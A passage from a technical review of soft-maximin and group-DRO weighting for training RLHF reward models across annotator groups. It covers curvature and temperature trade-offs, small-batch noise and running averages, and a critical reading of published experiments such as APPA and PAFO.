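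Lund and colleagues show that a limit does exist when every group has the same inputs, because the difference between two groups' gradients then doesn't depend on the coefficients. For other cases, they use an algorithm that tries a step and shortens it until the objective falls far enough below the highest of its last few values. They prove that the algorithm converges when every group's loss is convex and at least one is strongly convex. Each trial step requires computing the loss on the whole dataset, which takes little compute for their linear models but a lot for a large reward model.

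The log loss is safer because its gradient doesn't keep growing with the size of the error. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the features of two compared responses differ by a vector of length at most D. Each comparison then has a gradient no longer than D and a curvature of at most D²/4. In any direction, the group gradients lie between −D and D, and numbers in that range have a variance of at most D². The curvature of soft maximin is therefore at most

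D² · (1/4 + 1/τ)

At τ = 0.1 this limit is 10.25 · D², or 41 times the limit for fixed group weights. If every group judges the same pairs, two groups' gradients can differ by at most D, which lowers the limit to D² · (1/4 + 1/(4τ)), or 2.75 · D². Collecting every group's judgements on the same pairs therefore permits larger steps, and it also makes the group losses easier to compare.

These limits hold when the developer trains only the reward model's final layer. In a full network, the formula for the second derivative still applies, but the gradients can be larger. Common optimisers also rescale gradients before each step, so the table is useful for seeing how the limit changes with temperature, but not for choosing learning rates.

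### What the convergence proofs cover

For convex losses, smoothing can make training provably faster. The standard method for an objective with kinks needs about 100 times as many steps to make its error ten times smaller. Yurii Nesterov showed in 2005 that smoothing the maximum and then using accelerated gradient descent reduces this to about ten times as many. But his result assumes exact gradients, and noise from random batches can bring back the slower rate.

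To guarantee that soft maximin stays within 0.01 nats of the largest loss, the temperature τ must be at most 0.014 for two groups and 0.0023 for 75. A developer who doesn't need soft maximin to approximate the largest loss that closely can stay at τ = 0.1 and avoid the sharpest curvature.

Another option is to lower the temperature during training. Le (2025), in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization*, studies training against the worst small shift in the data, without dividing the data into groups. Le proves that the smoothed gradients approach valid gradients of the unsmoothed objective as the smoothing vanishes. Under further conditions, if the smoothing decreases at each iteration, the objective converges at a known rate, up to sampling error. The step size would normally have to shrink too, because the curvature grows as the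 temperature falls.

Group DRO has a guarantee that needs no fixed temperature. Panaganti and colleagues consider convex losses between 0 and M, with an adversary that updates the group weights exponentially. With the best step sizes, their bound says that after T steps the expected worst-group loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at most

R · S/√T + M · √(log G/(2T))

where R is the diameter of the allowed parameter region and S limits the typical size of the noisy gradients. Going from two groups to 75 makes the second part only 2.5 times larger, so having many groups isn't a serious obstacle in itself. Noisy gradients increase S, which slows convergence directly. The bound applies to the parameters averaged over all steps, and Panaganti and colleagues say that it isn't a guarantee for neural networks.

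*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* analyses the same game with mirror-prox. The model and the adversary each take a trial step, recompute their gradients there, and use those gradients to step from their original position. The proof assumes that every loss lies between 0 and 1, which limits the error in any single estimate. The log loss has no upper limit, and a margin of −5 gives a loss of about 5 nats. A developer would have to restrict the reward model's scores for either guarantee to apply.

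### How small batches distort the weights

Developers usually estimate group losses from a batch of comparisons. Suppose the losses within a group have a standard deviation of s, and the batch contains n of the group's comparisons. The estimated group loss then has a standard error of s/√n. Exponentiating it magnifies overestimates more than it shrinks underestimates. If the errors are roughly normal,

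average of exp(estimate/τ) = exp( [L_g + s²/(2nτ)] / τ )

so the group counts as if its loss were higher by s²/(2nτ). With s = 0.6, n = 8 and τ = 0.1, the inflation is 0.225 nats. That is more than twice the 0.09 nats by which soft maximin at this temperature improved on equal weights for the minority in the one-pair example. At τ = 0.01, the formula gives 2.25 nats.

Inflation changes the weights only if it differs between groups, and it is greater for groups with few comparisons in the batch or with widely varying losses. A group with 64 comparisons has an inflation of only 0.028 nats. If there are many groups, one with 8 comparisons could get up to seven times the average weight of an otherwise identical group with 64.

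The weights also jump from batch to batch. If two groups have the same true loss and 8 comparisons each, the difference between their estimated losses has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. At τ = 0.1, a difference of that size gives one group 20 times the other's weight, and in nearly half the batches one group gets more than 90% of the weight. Training then behaves much like hard maximin, except that it favours a group at random. At τ = 1, the same difference makes one group's weight only 1.35 times the other's.

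When each batch contains one comparison per group, soft maximin gives more weight to badly fitted comparisons instead of badly fitted groups. Comparisons with recording errors then get extra weight, even in a group that the model fits well on average.

Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, found a related problem in a method that weights a language model's sampled answers by their exponentiated rewards. They show that with three or more reward levels and a limited number of samples, the average update generally isn't the gradient of any fixed objective. Soft maximin on small batches is easier to interpret because its average update is the gradient of its average value over batches, although that average is higher than the objective the developer meant to minimise.

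### Temperature as a trade between two errors

Wang and colleagues analyse the choice of temperature in their work on regret-based fine-tuning, where they smooth a maximum over a chatbot's possible responses rather than over annotator groups. As with groups, smoothing changes the objective by at most τ log n, where n is now the number of possible responses. But the method can use only a few sampled responses, and the bound on its sampling error grows with the ratio of the largest sampling weight to the average one. If the values being exponentiated differ by at most 1 before division by τ, and every response is equally likely to be sampled, this ratio is at most 2.7 at τ = 1 but can reach 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

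The balance is different for annotator groups. There are far fewer groups than possible responses, so the approximation error is smaller at any given temperature. A large enough batch can also include every group, so the main remaining source of noise is the small number of comparisons per group.

Wang and colleagues also compared hard and soft versions of their method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The hard version reached a peak score of 1.17, below both standard training methods, while the soft version reached 1.43. The soft version also adjusted its allowance for reward errors during training, so smoothing accounts for only part of the difference. When they tested all four combinations of the two changes, both changes helped. Wang and colleagues say smoothing helps because the update depends less on a single noisy response. They tried temperatures from 1 to 10 and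 chose 2, so the result doesn't show how smoothing performs at low temperatures.

Hernandez and colleagues used lower temperatures (τ) of 0.1 and 0.3. They report that a smaller τ puts more weight on a few answers and requires tighter limits on how far the language model moves. These limits can be a stronger KL penalty, a narrower range for each update or fewer updates per batch. Their method favours high-scoring answers rather than protecting badly fitted groups, but the same caution applies to any training step that depends on a few large weights.

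### Making the group weights steadier

A developer whose group weights swing widely can look for the cause by changing one setting at a time. If larger batches reduce the swings, the loss estimates were too noisy. If a smaller learning rate helps and larger batches don't, the likely cause is switching between groups or sharp curvature.

For noisy estimates, the simplest remedy is a running average of each group's loss:

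new average = (1 − ρ) · old average + ρ · loss on the current batch

Panaganti and colleagues use ρ = 0.12. If the true loss changes slowly, this reduces the variance of the estimate to 6.4% of its single-batch value, so 8 comparisons per batch give about the same precision as 125 without smoothing. The inflation in the earlier example falls from 0.225 to 0.014 nats, and the typical weight ratio between two identical groups falls from 20 to about 2. But the estimates lag by about seven steps on average, which matters most early in training, when losses change quickly.

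Panaganti and colleagues tested the idea in what they call a toy study on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. They divided the problems into groups and measured the share that the model solved on the first attempt in its worst group. Training without group weights reached 33.9%. A version of group DRO reached 37.7%, but its weights collapsed onto about 12 groups. With running averages, the result was 39.6%, and about 24 groups kept substantial weight.

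The running-average version also corrected for how often each group appeared in the data, so averaging may not explain the whole gain. Panaganti and colleagues give no margin of error for the 1.9-point difference. The test used mathematics problems, which have correct answers, so it doesn't show how steady the weights would be when annotators want opposite things.

Their main method also clips the running averages before exponentiating them and caps each group's multiplier at 15, but it doesn't rescale the multipliers to sum to one. If every group's loss rises by 1, each multiplier nearly doubles, and the gradient grows with it. Soft maximin's weights always sum to one, so the same rise doesn't change them. Reweighting also lengthened the stage that computes the weights, from 0.04 to 0.36 seconds per step for a model with four billion parameters.

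*STaR-DRO* (2026), a method for tasks whose outputs have several linked parts, limits the weights more tightly. The paper describes raw group DRO weights as highly variable and a cause of brittle training. The method converts them into multipliers between 1 and a chosen ceiling, U. A group with an equal share of the weight or less has a multiplier of 1, and a group with all the weight can reach U. The ceiling limits the damage from a bad estimate, but it also limits the protection for a neglected group. In the one-pair example, U = 3 would limit the minority's share to 75%, but hard maximin needs 80%.

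Updating the group weights more slowly also reduces noise, because each batch then has little influence. Group DRO does this, but it takes longer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways of correcting classifiers that rely on misleading cues. Group DRO generally gave a stronger correction than retraining only the last layer, but it often needed several hundred passes through the training data to become stable, and sometimes over a thousand, while last-layer retraining usually needed a few. Reward models are typically trained for only a few passes, so slowly updated weights may not have time to reach useful values, although each pass through a large preference dataset contains many more steps.

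Group-balanced batches include every group in each loss estimate. If a group supplies 1% of the comparisons and the developer draws batches of 64 at random, about half the batches contain no comparisons from that group. Dividing by the group's share corrects its average influence, but its gradients are then infrequent and large. Balanced batches spread the same influence evenly across steps. With 75 countries and 8 comparisons from each, however, a batch would need 600 comparisons. If that is too large, the developer can sample some of the countries at each step and keep running averages for the rest.

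*GRAIN* (2026) instead changes how it combines gradients. It divides each batch into parts, which need not correspond to annotator groups, and aims to make training depend less on the random seed. It argues that conflicting gradients can cancel in the average and leave almost no update, so it chooses the weights that make the weighted average of the parts' gradients as short as possible. The resulting update can't be longer than the ordinary average, which is one of the candidates, but it gives a direction in which a small enough step makes no part's loss worse.

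Applied to annotator groups, this rule would be stable, but how the model treats the minority would depend on where training starts. In the one-pair example, the majority's and minority's gradients have opposite signs whenever the predicted preference for A is between 40% and 90%. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is then zero, so training stops. A model that starts at 50% stays there, while one that starts at 95% stops at 90%.

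### Memorising a small group's comparisons

Balanced batches reuse a small group's data many times. Suppose one of two groups supplies 100 of the 10,000 comparisons. After 10,000 draws in balanced batches, each of that group's comparisons has appeared about 50 times. A large reward model may memorise them, which lowers the group's training loss without improving predictions for the group's other members.

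Once the reward model has memorised a group's training comparisons, both maximin rules stop protecting that group. If its training loss is 0.05 and another group's is 0.50, soft maximin at τ = 0.1 gives the memorised group about 1% of the other's weight, and hard maximin gives it none. The training curves may still look steady, because the model's poor performance on the memorised group appears only on new comparisons. Regularisation helps by keeping training losses informative about performance on new data, as Sagawa and colleagues found for group DRO.

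The developer can also calculate the weights from comparisons held out from training. Holding out 20 of the small group's 100 comparisons gives an unbiased estimate of its loss, but with a standard error of 0.13 nats if s = 0.6. At τ = 0.1, an error of that size changes the group's weight relative to another group's by a factor of nearly four. At τ = 0.5 the factor is 1.3, so a developer who relies on small held-out samples needs a higher temperature.

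## What experiments have measured

The case for soft maximin has rested mostly on worked examples in which everyone's preferences are known. The experiments on language models that compare an average, a minimum and something in between apply these rules after reward modelling. They combine the scores of several reward models while fine-tuning the chatbot, rather than training one reward model on the groups' losses. They can still show whether a softer rule serves the worst-off group better than a hard one.

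### Summaries under five settings

Park and colleagues, whose axioms support log-sum-exp, tested their formula on summaries of Reddit posts. They set α to −∞ (the minimum), −1, 0 (the average), 1 and ∞ (the maximum). Setting α to −1 corresponds to soft maximin on rewards at τ = 1.

The combined rewards represented a summary's accuracy, its coverage of the post and its coherence, so the minimum protects a summary's weakest quality, not a group of people. The results are unscored sample summaries for the first five test posts. In one post, the writer's mother wakes them with a loud television and they take revenge by playing "Gangnam Style" on repeat. The minimum produced a summary in which the writer makes a racket while asleep. With α = −1, the mother wakes the writer by watching them play video games. The average also produced a garbled summary. Five posts can't show which setting is best,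 and this example gives no sign that protecting the weakest quality makes summaries more accurate.

Park and colleagues ran another experiment that did use individual annotators. They took the five people who had labelled the most comparisons, sampled 5,373 comparisons from each for training, and compared an ordinary reward model with personalised and clustered ones. With Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the best personalised and clustered versions predicted the annotators' choices significantly better than the ordinary one (p < 0.006). The five annotators' preferences evidently differ enough for a reward model to make use of the differences. However, the experiment provides no evidence about α, because Park and colleagues didn't combine the five annotators' rewards.

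### Countries as groups

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, treated countries as groups. "Federated" means each group keeps its data and sends only scores to a central server. They fine-tuned Google's small Gemma-2-2B model on 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. The model either gave each option a probability or ranked the options.

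The scores came from PluralLLM, a separate model that uses a few examples of a country's answers to predict how its people would answer other questions. The closer the chatbot's answer was to that prediction, the higher the country's score. The prompt asked about "a typical group" without naming a country. In this respect the test is harder than the survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, where the prompt named the country.

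Srewa and colleagues compared the average, the minimum and the maximum of the countries' scores with an adaptive rule of their own:

log[ (1/G) · Σ exp(w_g · r_g) ], where w_g is proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1)

Here r_g is group g's score for the current answer, h_g summarises its past scores, and the weights w_g sum to one. Groups with low past scores get more weight. The rule switches to the plain average when a fairness index reaches 0.9. For each question, the index is 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean, so it equals 1 when all the groups have the same score.

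For rankings, the main measure is a position score, which the paper calls the Borda reward. With four options, a ranking earns 0.4 if it puts the right option first, 0.3 if second, 0.2 if third and 0.1 if last. A random ranking gets 0.25 on average. The table shows the worst-served country's position score after training on each of three rewards. Before reinforcement learning, that country's score was 0.41.

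| Reward used in training | Average | Minimum | Maximum | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Position score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Exact match | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The minimum never gives the highest result, even though its purpose is to help the worst-served country. The maximum, which trains on the best-served country's score alone, gives the highest or joint highest result in two of the three rows. This is easier to explain if the countries mostly agree on rankings than if they want opposite ones, though differences of a few hundredths may also be noise. Srewa and colleagues give no margins of error and acknowledge that this survey may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

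The paper recommends the adaptive rule trained on the position score. Among the rules trained on that score, it had the highest average across countries, 0.61, compared with 0.58 for the plain-average rule and 0.53 for the minimum rule. The paper's discussion also gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but its results table shows 0.45, slightly below the plain-average rule's 0.47.

The adaptive rule may barely have been active in the probability task. Before reinforcement learning began, the fairness index was already 0.98 on one main measure and 0.97 on another. Both values are above the 0.9 threshold, so training on either measure would have started with the plain average. The results for the two rules are almost identical in much of this task.

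The printed formulas also leave it unclear whether the minimum selected the worst-served or the best-served country. Two of the rewards on this task are distances, which fall as an answer improves, so taking the minimum would select the best-served country. The training code may have reversed the sign.

### APPA on three models and two surveys

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) tested a revised version of the adaptive rule on two more models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, and on a second survey, OpinionQA, which groups Americans by traits such as religion, income and party. They call the Pew survey GlobalQA. They raised the threshold for switching to the plain average from 0.9 to 0.99, so the adaptive weights stay in use longer. Each group's record is now a running average in which the newest round has a weight of one fifth.

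Each cell in the table gives the average score across groups, followed by the worst group's score. For probabilities, the score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For rankings, it is the position score.

| Task | Model | Before reinforcement learning | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, probabilities | Gemma | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
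| | Llama | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| | Qwen | 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| GlobalQA, rankings | Gemma | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| | Llama | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| | Qwen | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| OpinionQA, rankings | Gemma | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
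| | Llama | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| | Qwen | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

On GlobalQA, APPA has the highest average and the highest worst-group score with every model, on both tasks. It also leads for OpinionQA probabilities with Gemma and Llama, where its worst-group scores are 0.842 and 0.841 and no other rule exceeds 0.828. (For this task the score measures how far probability would have to move along the ordered answer scale.)

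The other OpinionQA results are less favourable. With Llama, the minimum gives the worst group a better ranking score than APPA does, 0.294 against 0.285, but its average score is much lower, 0.434 against 0.499. Theory predicts this trade-off, and Qwen's rankings show a smaller version of it. With Gemma, the plain average has the best average score, 0.518 against APPA's 0.503, and the worst-group scores are nearly equal. For probabilities with Qwen, the minimum even has the higher average, 0.823 against 0.780. Srewa and colleagues suggest that such a small model responds too weakly to the training signal for the adaptive weights to help.

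APPA's advertised gain of up to 28% for the worst group matches Gemma's rankings on GlobalQA, where the worst group scores 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with the plain average. But the worst group scored 0.434 before any fine-tuning, and supervised fine-tuning on each question's most popular answer cut this to 0.329. APPA's gain over the original model is about 6%, and both the average and the minimum leave the worst group below its original score.

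With either Gemma or Qwen, none of the three rules raised the worst group's score on OpinionQA rankings above its level before reinforcement learning. The scores were between 0.21 and 0.32, close to what random rankings would get on questions with four options.

### Why APPA beats the average at its own aim

The plain average trains the model to maximise the average score. If training had fully succeeded, no other rule could reach a much higher average, apart from differences between training and test questions. Yet APPA has the higher average in eight of the table's nine rows. Some runs must therefore have stopped well short of the best answers for their own rule, so the comparison partly measures how well each run trained.

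Training on the plain average failed most clearly for Qwen's probabilities on GlobalQA, where the average score was 0.730 before reinforcement learning and 0.726 after. APPA's lead of almost 0.1 over that run is better evidence that the run failed than that averaging is unfair. A smoother or better-scaled reward might still make such failures rarer, which would be a practical advantage, but showing that would take several runs of each rule. The tables give only one result per setting, with no margin of error.

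The fairness index is also inconclusive. For GlobalQA probabilities, it is about 0.97 under the average and above 0.999 under the minimum and APPA. But the average's index is 0.030 below the minimum's in eight of the nine combinations of model and measure, which is oddly regular for separately trained models. The average and the minimum also have almost the same worst-group scores with Gemma and Llama. The worst-group scores are the safer guide to how each group fared.

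### How much of APPA is soft maximin

APPA's formula contains a log-sum-exp, but that part does very little. In Park and colleagues' version, protecting low-scoring groups requires a negative exponent. APPA's exponents w_g · r_g are positive, so the exponential slightly favours groups that already score well. With eight equally weighted groups, each exponent lies between 0 and 1/8, and the exponential can change a group's influence by at most 13%. Over so narrow a range, the formula is close to a straight line:

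log[ (1/G) · Σ exp(w_g · r_g) ] ≈ (1/G) · Σ w_g · r_g

The division by G has no effect, because the training procedure rescales the rewards in each batch. APPA is therefore nearly a weighted average, and its protection for the worst-off comes from the weights. These are proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1), which is soft maximin's weighting formula at τ = 0.1, with 1 − h_g, the shortfall from a perfect record, in place of the group loss. So APPA is a form of soft maximin after all, applied to running averages of the groups' scores. (The temperature isn't comparable with one in nats, because these scores run from 0 to 1.)

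Any fixed negative α gives more weight to poorly served groups, although Srewa and colleagues argue that a single fixed α can't. At α = −10, a group that scores 0.1 lower than another gets 2.7 times as much weight, the same ratio that APPA gives for a difference of 0.1 in past scores. A fixed negative α would have been the natural alternative to test, but the experiments include only the average and the minimum.

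The minimum is also a different calculation from a hard version of APPA. In the 2025 formulas, the minimum takes the lowest score separately for each question, so the protected country can change from one question to the next. APPA's weights follow each group's record over many questions. If the 2026 experiments kept the earlier formula, then APPA differs from the minimum both in spreading weight across groups and in basing that weight on their records over many questions, and the results can't separate the effects of these two differences. A cleaner test would lower APPA's temperature until nearly all the weight fell on the group with the worst record. Srewa and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 throughout and left a fuller search to future work.

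The weights can't easily explain the pattern of gains, either. With Gemma on GlobalQA probabilities, the plain average leaves the worst group only 0.027 below the mean. At a temperature of 0.1, this gives the worst group about 1.3 times the weight of a group at the mean, which is close to equal weighting, but APPA still raises that group's score by 0.031. On OpinionQA rankings, the gap is 0.209, which would give the worst group about eight times the weight, and APPA raises its score by only 0.006. Llama shows the same contrast. The largest gain for these two models is 0.102, on Gemma's GlobalQA rankings, where the ratio is about 3. If the weighting caused the gains, stronger weighting should generally have produced larger ones, unless the OpinionQA groups disagree so much that no ranking could serve the worst group better.

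All these scores depend on PluralLLM, whose predictions were used both to reward the chatbot during training and to score it afterwards. No one from the surveyed groups judged the chatbot's answers. The predictions fill gaps in the surveys, which have answers from many countries to only some of the questions. But if PluralLLM predicts a small country's opinions badly, a chatbot that matches those predictions gets a high score while still serving the country poorly. Survey questions also suit this test because they have a fixed list of answers, which lets the researchers compare the groups' opinions directly. Open-ended conversation allows many more responses, including ones that might satisfy groups whose survey answers conflict.

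### Tests on a single reward model

Researchers have trained one reward model on several groups, but they have not compared soft and hard maximin. Zhao and colleagues sorted users by how common their preferences were and tried several ways of helping the minority. The table gives accuracy in per cent on their two benchmarks, first for the majority and then for the minority.

| Training | Personal-LLM | DSP |
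|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 87.9 / 56.7 | 78.8 / 31.5 |
| Reweighting | 90.1 / 73.3 | 76.4 / 72.7 |
| PAFO | 91.1 / 75.0 | 78.7 / 74.5 |

PAFO, the paper's own method, first trains a reward model for each group and then trains a single model to reproduce each group's margins. Reweighting improves the minority's results by 17 points on one benchmark and 41 on the other, and PAFO adds fewer than two points to each. For the majority, reweighting lowers results by 2.4 points on DSP and improves them on Personal-LLM. The minority's gains agree with the earlier calculation, in which equal weights delivered most of the benefit that hard maximin could.

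These results come from personalised reward models, which also use a person's earlier choices, so helping the minority needn't harm the majority much. The trade-off could be far worse when a model has to give everyone the same score. Zhao and colleagues also report no results for a hard or soft worst-group loss, so it is unknown whether either would have done better than reweighting.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) varies how cautiously a reward model is trained. The model trains against the worst shift an adversary could make to the training distribution, up to a limit ρ. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy improved as ρ rose to 0.2 and then fell. On one set of reasoning tasks, accuracy increased by 23.4%. The paper attributes the later fall to the very wide range of shifts the model has to withstand when ρ is larger. This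 supports moderate caution over both ordinary training and extreme caution. But the experiment has no annotator groups, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether a minority is better served.

The closest method to the missing comparison is in Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*. They divide each training batch into cells and minimise

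τ · log[ Σ p_g · exp(L_g/τ) ]

where L_g is the average loss in cell g and p_g is a fixed reference weight. If the cells are annotator groups and the reference weights are equal, this is exactly soft maximin. Reversing both signs gives extra weight to the cells that the model fits best, as Dr. DPO does for single comparisons. The procedure treats τ as a setting to tune, together with techniques such as label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of each label.

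Hanselle and colleagues tested their framework on image and reward-modelling tasks. The best method depended on the task, the measure of success and the data used for tuning, and combinations often beat the best single technique. This gives developers reason to be wary of copying a temperature from someone else's experiment. However, the finding concerns how to choose among robustness methods, not how a minority's loss changes as τ falls.

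No published experiment appears to have trained one reward model on labelled annotator groups with both hard and soft maximin and compared the results across temperatures. Chakraborty et al. and Ramesh et al. tested worst-group rules, but not a soft version at a fixed temperature. Khan et al. compared hard and soft versions, but in a speech model whose groups didn't have to share an answer.

Using existing data from Park and colleagues' study, a researcher could treat each of the five annotators as a group and train the same reward model with equal weights, with soft maximin at several temperatures, and with hard maximin. Each annotator has 5,373 comparisons for training and 1,238 for validation. Because these amounts are the same for everyone, weighting annotators equally gives the same average loss as pooling their data, and any change from that baseline in the worst-fitted annotator's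 loss would come from the maximin rule.

The validation set is also large enough to detect a difference like the one in the earlier one-pair example, where going from τ = 0.1 to hard maximin lowered the minority's loss by 0.02 nats. If all 1,238 comparisons were like that pair, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.003 nats. Differences between training runs would probably be larger, so each rule would need several runs. The researcher would also have to check that the worst-fitted person hadn't judged harder pairs or answered less consistently than the other four.
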